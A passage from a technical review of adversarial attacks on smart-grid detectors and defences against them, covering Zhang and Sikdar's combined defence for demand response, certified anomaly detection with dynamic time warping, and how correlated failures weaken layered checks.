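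None of these attackers is adaptive, because they choose the size and timing of the extra load without considering the detector. An attacker who knew the detector's threshold could increase the load slowly enough to stay below it.

### A combined defence for demand response

In some demand response schemes, households send the utility their planned consumption for each half-hour of the next day, and the utility adjusts its prices accordingly. A household that sends false plans can lower its own bill at others' expense. *A Novel Adversarial FDI Attack and Defense Mechanism for Smart Grid Demand-Response* (Zhang and Sikdar, 2024) tested neural networks that classify each plan as normal or manipulated.

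They first developed a stronger attack, which uses five kinds of network as substitutes for the unknown detector. Against detectors not used to build it, the attack succeeded in 76% of cases on average, compared with 34 to 36% for two older methods. It also kept the day's total consumption almost unchanged, so a check on the daily total would miss it, just as a check on the average price misses a mirrored forecast.

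Their defence adds noise to the manipulated plans in the training data, merges the internal features of three networks before making a decision, and penalises confident mistakes more heavily. They compared it with single networks trained on PGD perturbations.

| Detector | Manipulated plans missed | Normal plans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, PGD | 23% | 27% |
| Feed-forward network, PGD | 41% | 16% |
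| Recurrent network, PGD | 34% | 24% |
| Combined defence, weak noise | 20% | 45% |
| Combined defence, medium noise | 29% | 34% |
| Combined defence, strong noise | 48% | 18% |

Zhang and Sikdar emphasise that the version with weak noise let through the fewest attacks. Successful attacks fell from 21.6% of all test plans with the best single network to 18.1%. But the weak-noise version also flagged 360 of 798 normal plans, compared with 218 of 797 for the single network. With medium noise, the combined defence was worse than the convolutional network on both measures, and with strong noise it was worse than the feed-forward network on both. The weak-noise version may therefore have caught more attacks only because it raised alarms more readily. Lowering the convolutional network's threshold until it raised as many false alarms would show whether the combination helps.

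The false-alarm figures come from the adversarial test. On the standard test data, every detector classified about 98% of plans correctly but missed around a third of ordinary manipulations.

The attack data came from undefended networks, and Zhang and Sikdar don't describe computing new attacks against the finished defence. The 18.1% figure therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

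### A detector with a guarantee

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) certifies an anomaly detector much as randomised smoothing certifies a forecast. If an attacker changes the data by no more than a certain distance, the detector's decision stays the same, however much the attacker knows.

They measure distance with dynamic time warping, which can stretch or shift a series in time before comparing it with another. If an evening peak arrives 15 minutes late, a point-by-point comparison gives large differences, but dynamic time warping gives almost none. A guarantee based on it therefore also covers attackers who slightly delay or stretch the data.

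The method adds random noise to 1,000 copies of the input and takes the median of their anomaly scores. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a change with a combined size of 0.25 can raise the median no higher than the 69th percentile of the original scores, because Φ(0.25 ÷ 0.5) = 0.69. If 75% of the copies score below the alarm threshold, no change of that size can cause a false alarm. In practice, the method leaves a margin for sampling error.

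Converting this guarantee to dynamic time warping makes it smaller, especially for data that change quickly. With 1,000 copies and this much noise, the method can certify a combined change of at most about 1.2. For a window of 50 values, the conversion then leaves nothing unless values typically lie within about 0.17 of the highest and lowest values up to four steps away. If the data are standardised, hourly load varies much more than that and would probably get no certificate, although minute-by-minute readings might. (A few of the published certificates, with distances up to 2.3, are larger than this limit allows and need checking.)

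A certificate guarantees that a detector's decision is stable, but the decision can still be wrong. Across 24 combinations of dataset and detector, the share of inputs with a certificate ranged from 10.6% to 99.9%. The detector with the highest share was almost useless, with an F1 score of 0.003.

The certified defence had mixed effects on accuracy when there was no attack. One detector's F1 score fell from 0.911 to 0.706 on one dataset and rose from 0.794 to 0.961 on another. On data from a water system, an attack larger than most of the certificates cover cut an undefended detector's F1 score from 0.516 to 0.240. The certified version scored 0.525 under the same attack.

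### When two checks fail together

If one check misses 10% of attacks and another also misses 10%, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss 1%. That is true only if their failures are independent. In general,

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses.

| Relationship between the failures | Attacks that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1% |
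| The second misses half of what the first misses | 5% |
| Both miss the same attacks | 10% |
| The attacker uses only attacks that pass both | 100% |

Two detectors that examine the same load data will probably both miss small, gradual changes. The last row describes an adaptive attacker. If 1% of possible attacks pass both checks, an attacker with copies of the detectors can privately search for one that works. An attacker without copies would need about 100 live attempts on average and set off alarms in 99 of them. Keeping the detectors secret and responding to alarms helps, but this protection disappears if somebody leaks the detectors.

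Checks are more likely to fail independently if they use different data, such as forecasts from two weather services. Using different models on the same data gives less independence, as Ghafouri and colleagues' averaged predictions showed.

Additional checks also raise more false alarms. If two checks each wrongly flag 1% of clean inputs and either can raise an alarm, up to 2% of clean inputs trigger one, or up to about 175 a year for an hourly model. Requiring both checks to agree reduces this to about one a year if their errors are independent. However, if each check catches 90% of attacks, requiring agreement lowers the share caught from 99% to 81%.

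Some defences work together whether or not they are independent. In the linear forecast 2a − b + 0.5c, a data check that reliably halves the attack budget and training that halves the weights would together cut the largest shift from 0.35 to about 0.09, a quarter of the original. This holds even if the attacker knows both defences, although the smaller weights raise the error on clean data.

The published combinations in energy mostly join a detector to something else:

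- Madabhushi and Dewri combined a detector with adversarial training. The price is a tendency to predict too little, and the extra computing falls mainly in training.
- Zhang and Sikdar's defence has to run three networks for each decision, and the version that caught the most attacks also raised the most false alarms.
- The Brazilian solar study joined a detector to a rule that replaces suspicious data, which delays the information that reaches the forecasting model.
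- Shi and colleagues added repair and a simple backup forecast to their detector, which wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean inputs.

A certified detector would add more computation than any of these, because it runs 1,000 times per input. Madabhushi and Dewri's networks take 14 to 19 milliseconds to make one prediction, so 1,000 predictions in sequence would take up to 19 seconds. That is fast enough for a model that runs every minute, and running the predictions in parallel would take less time.
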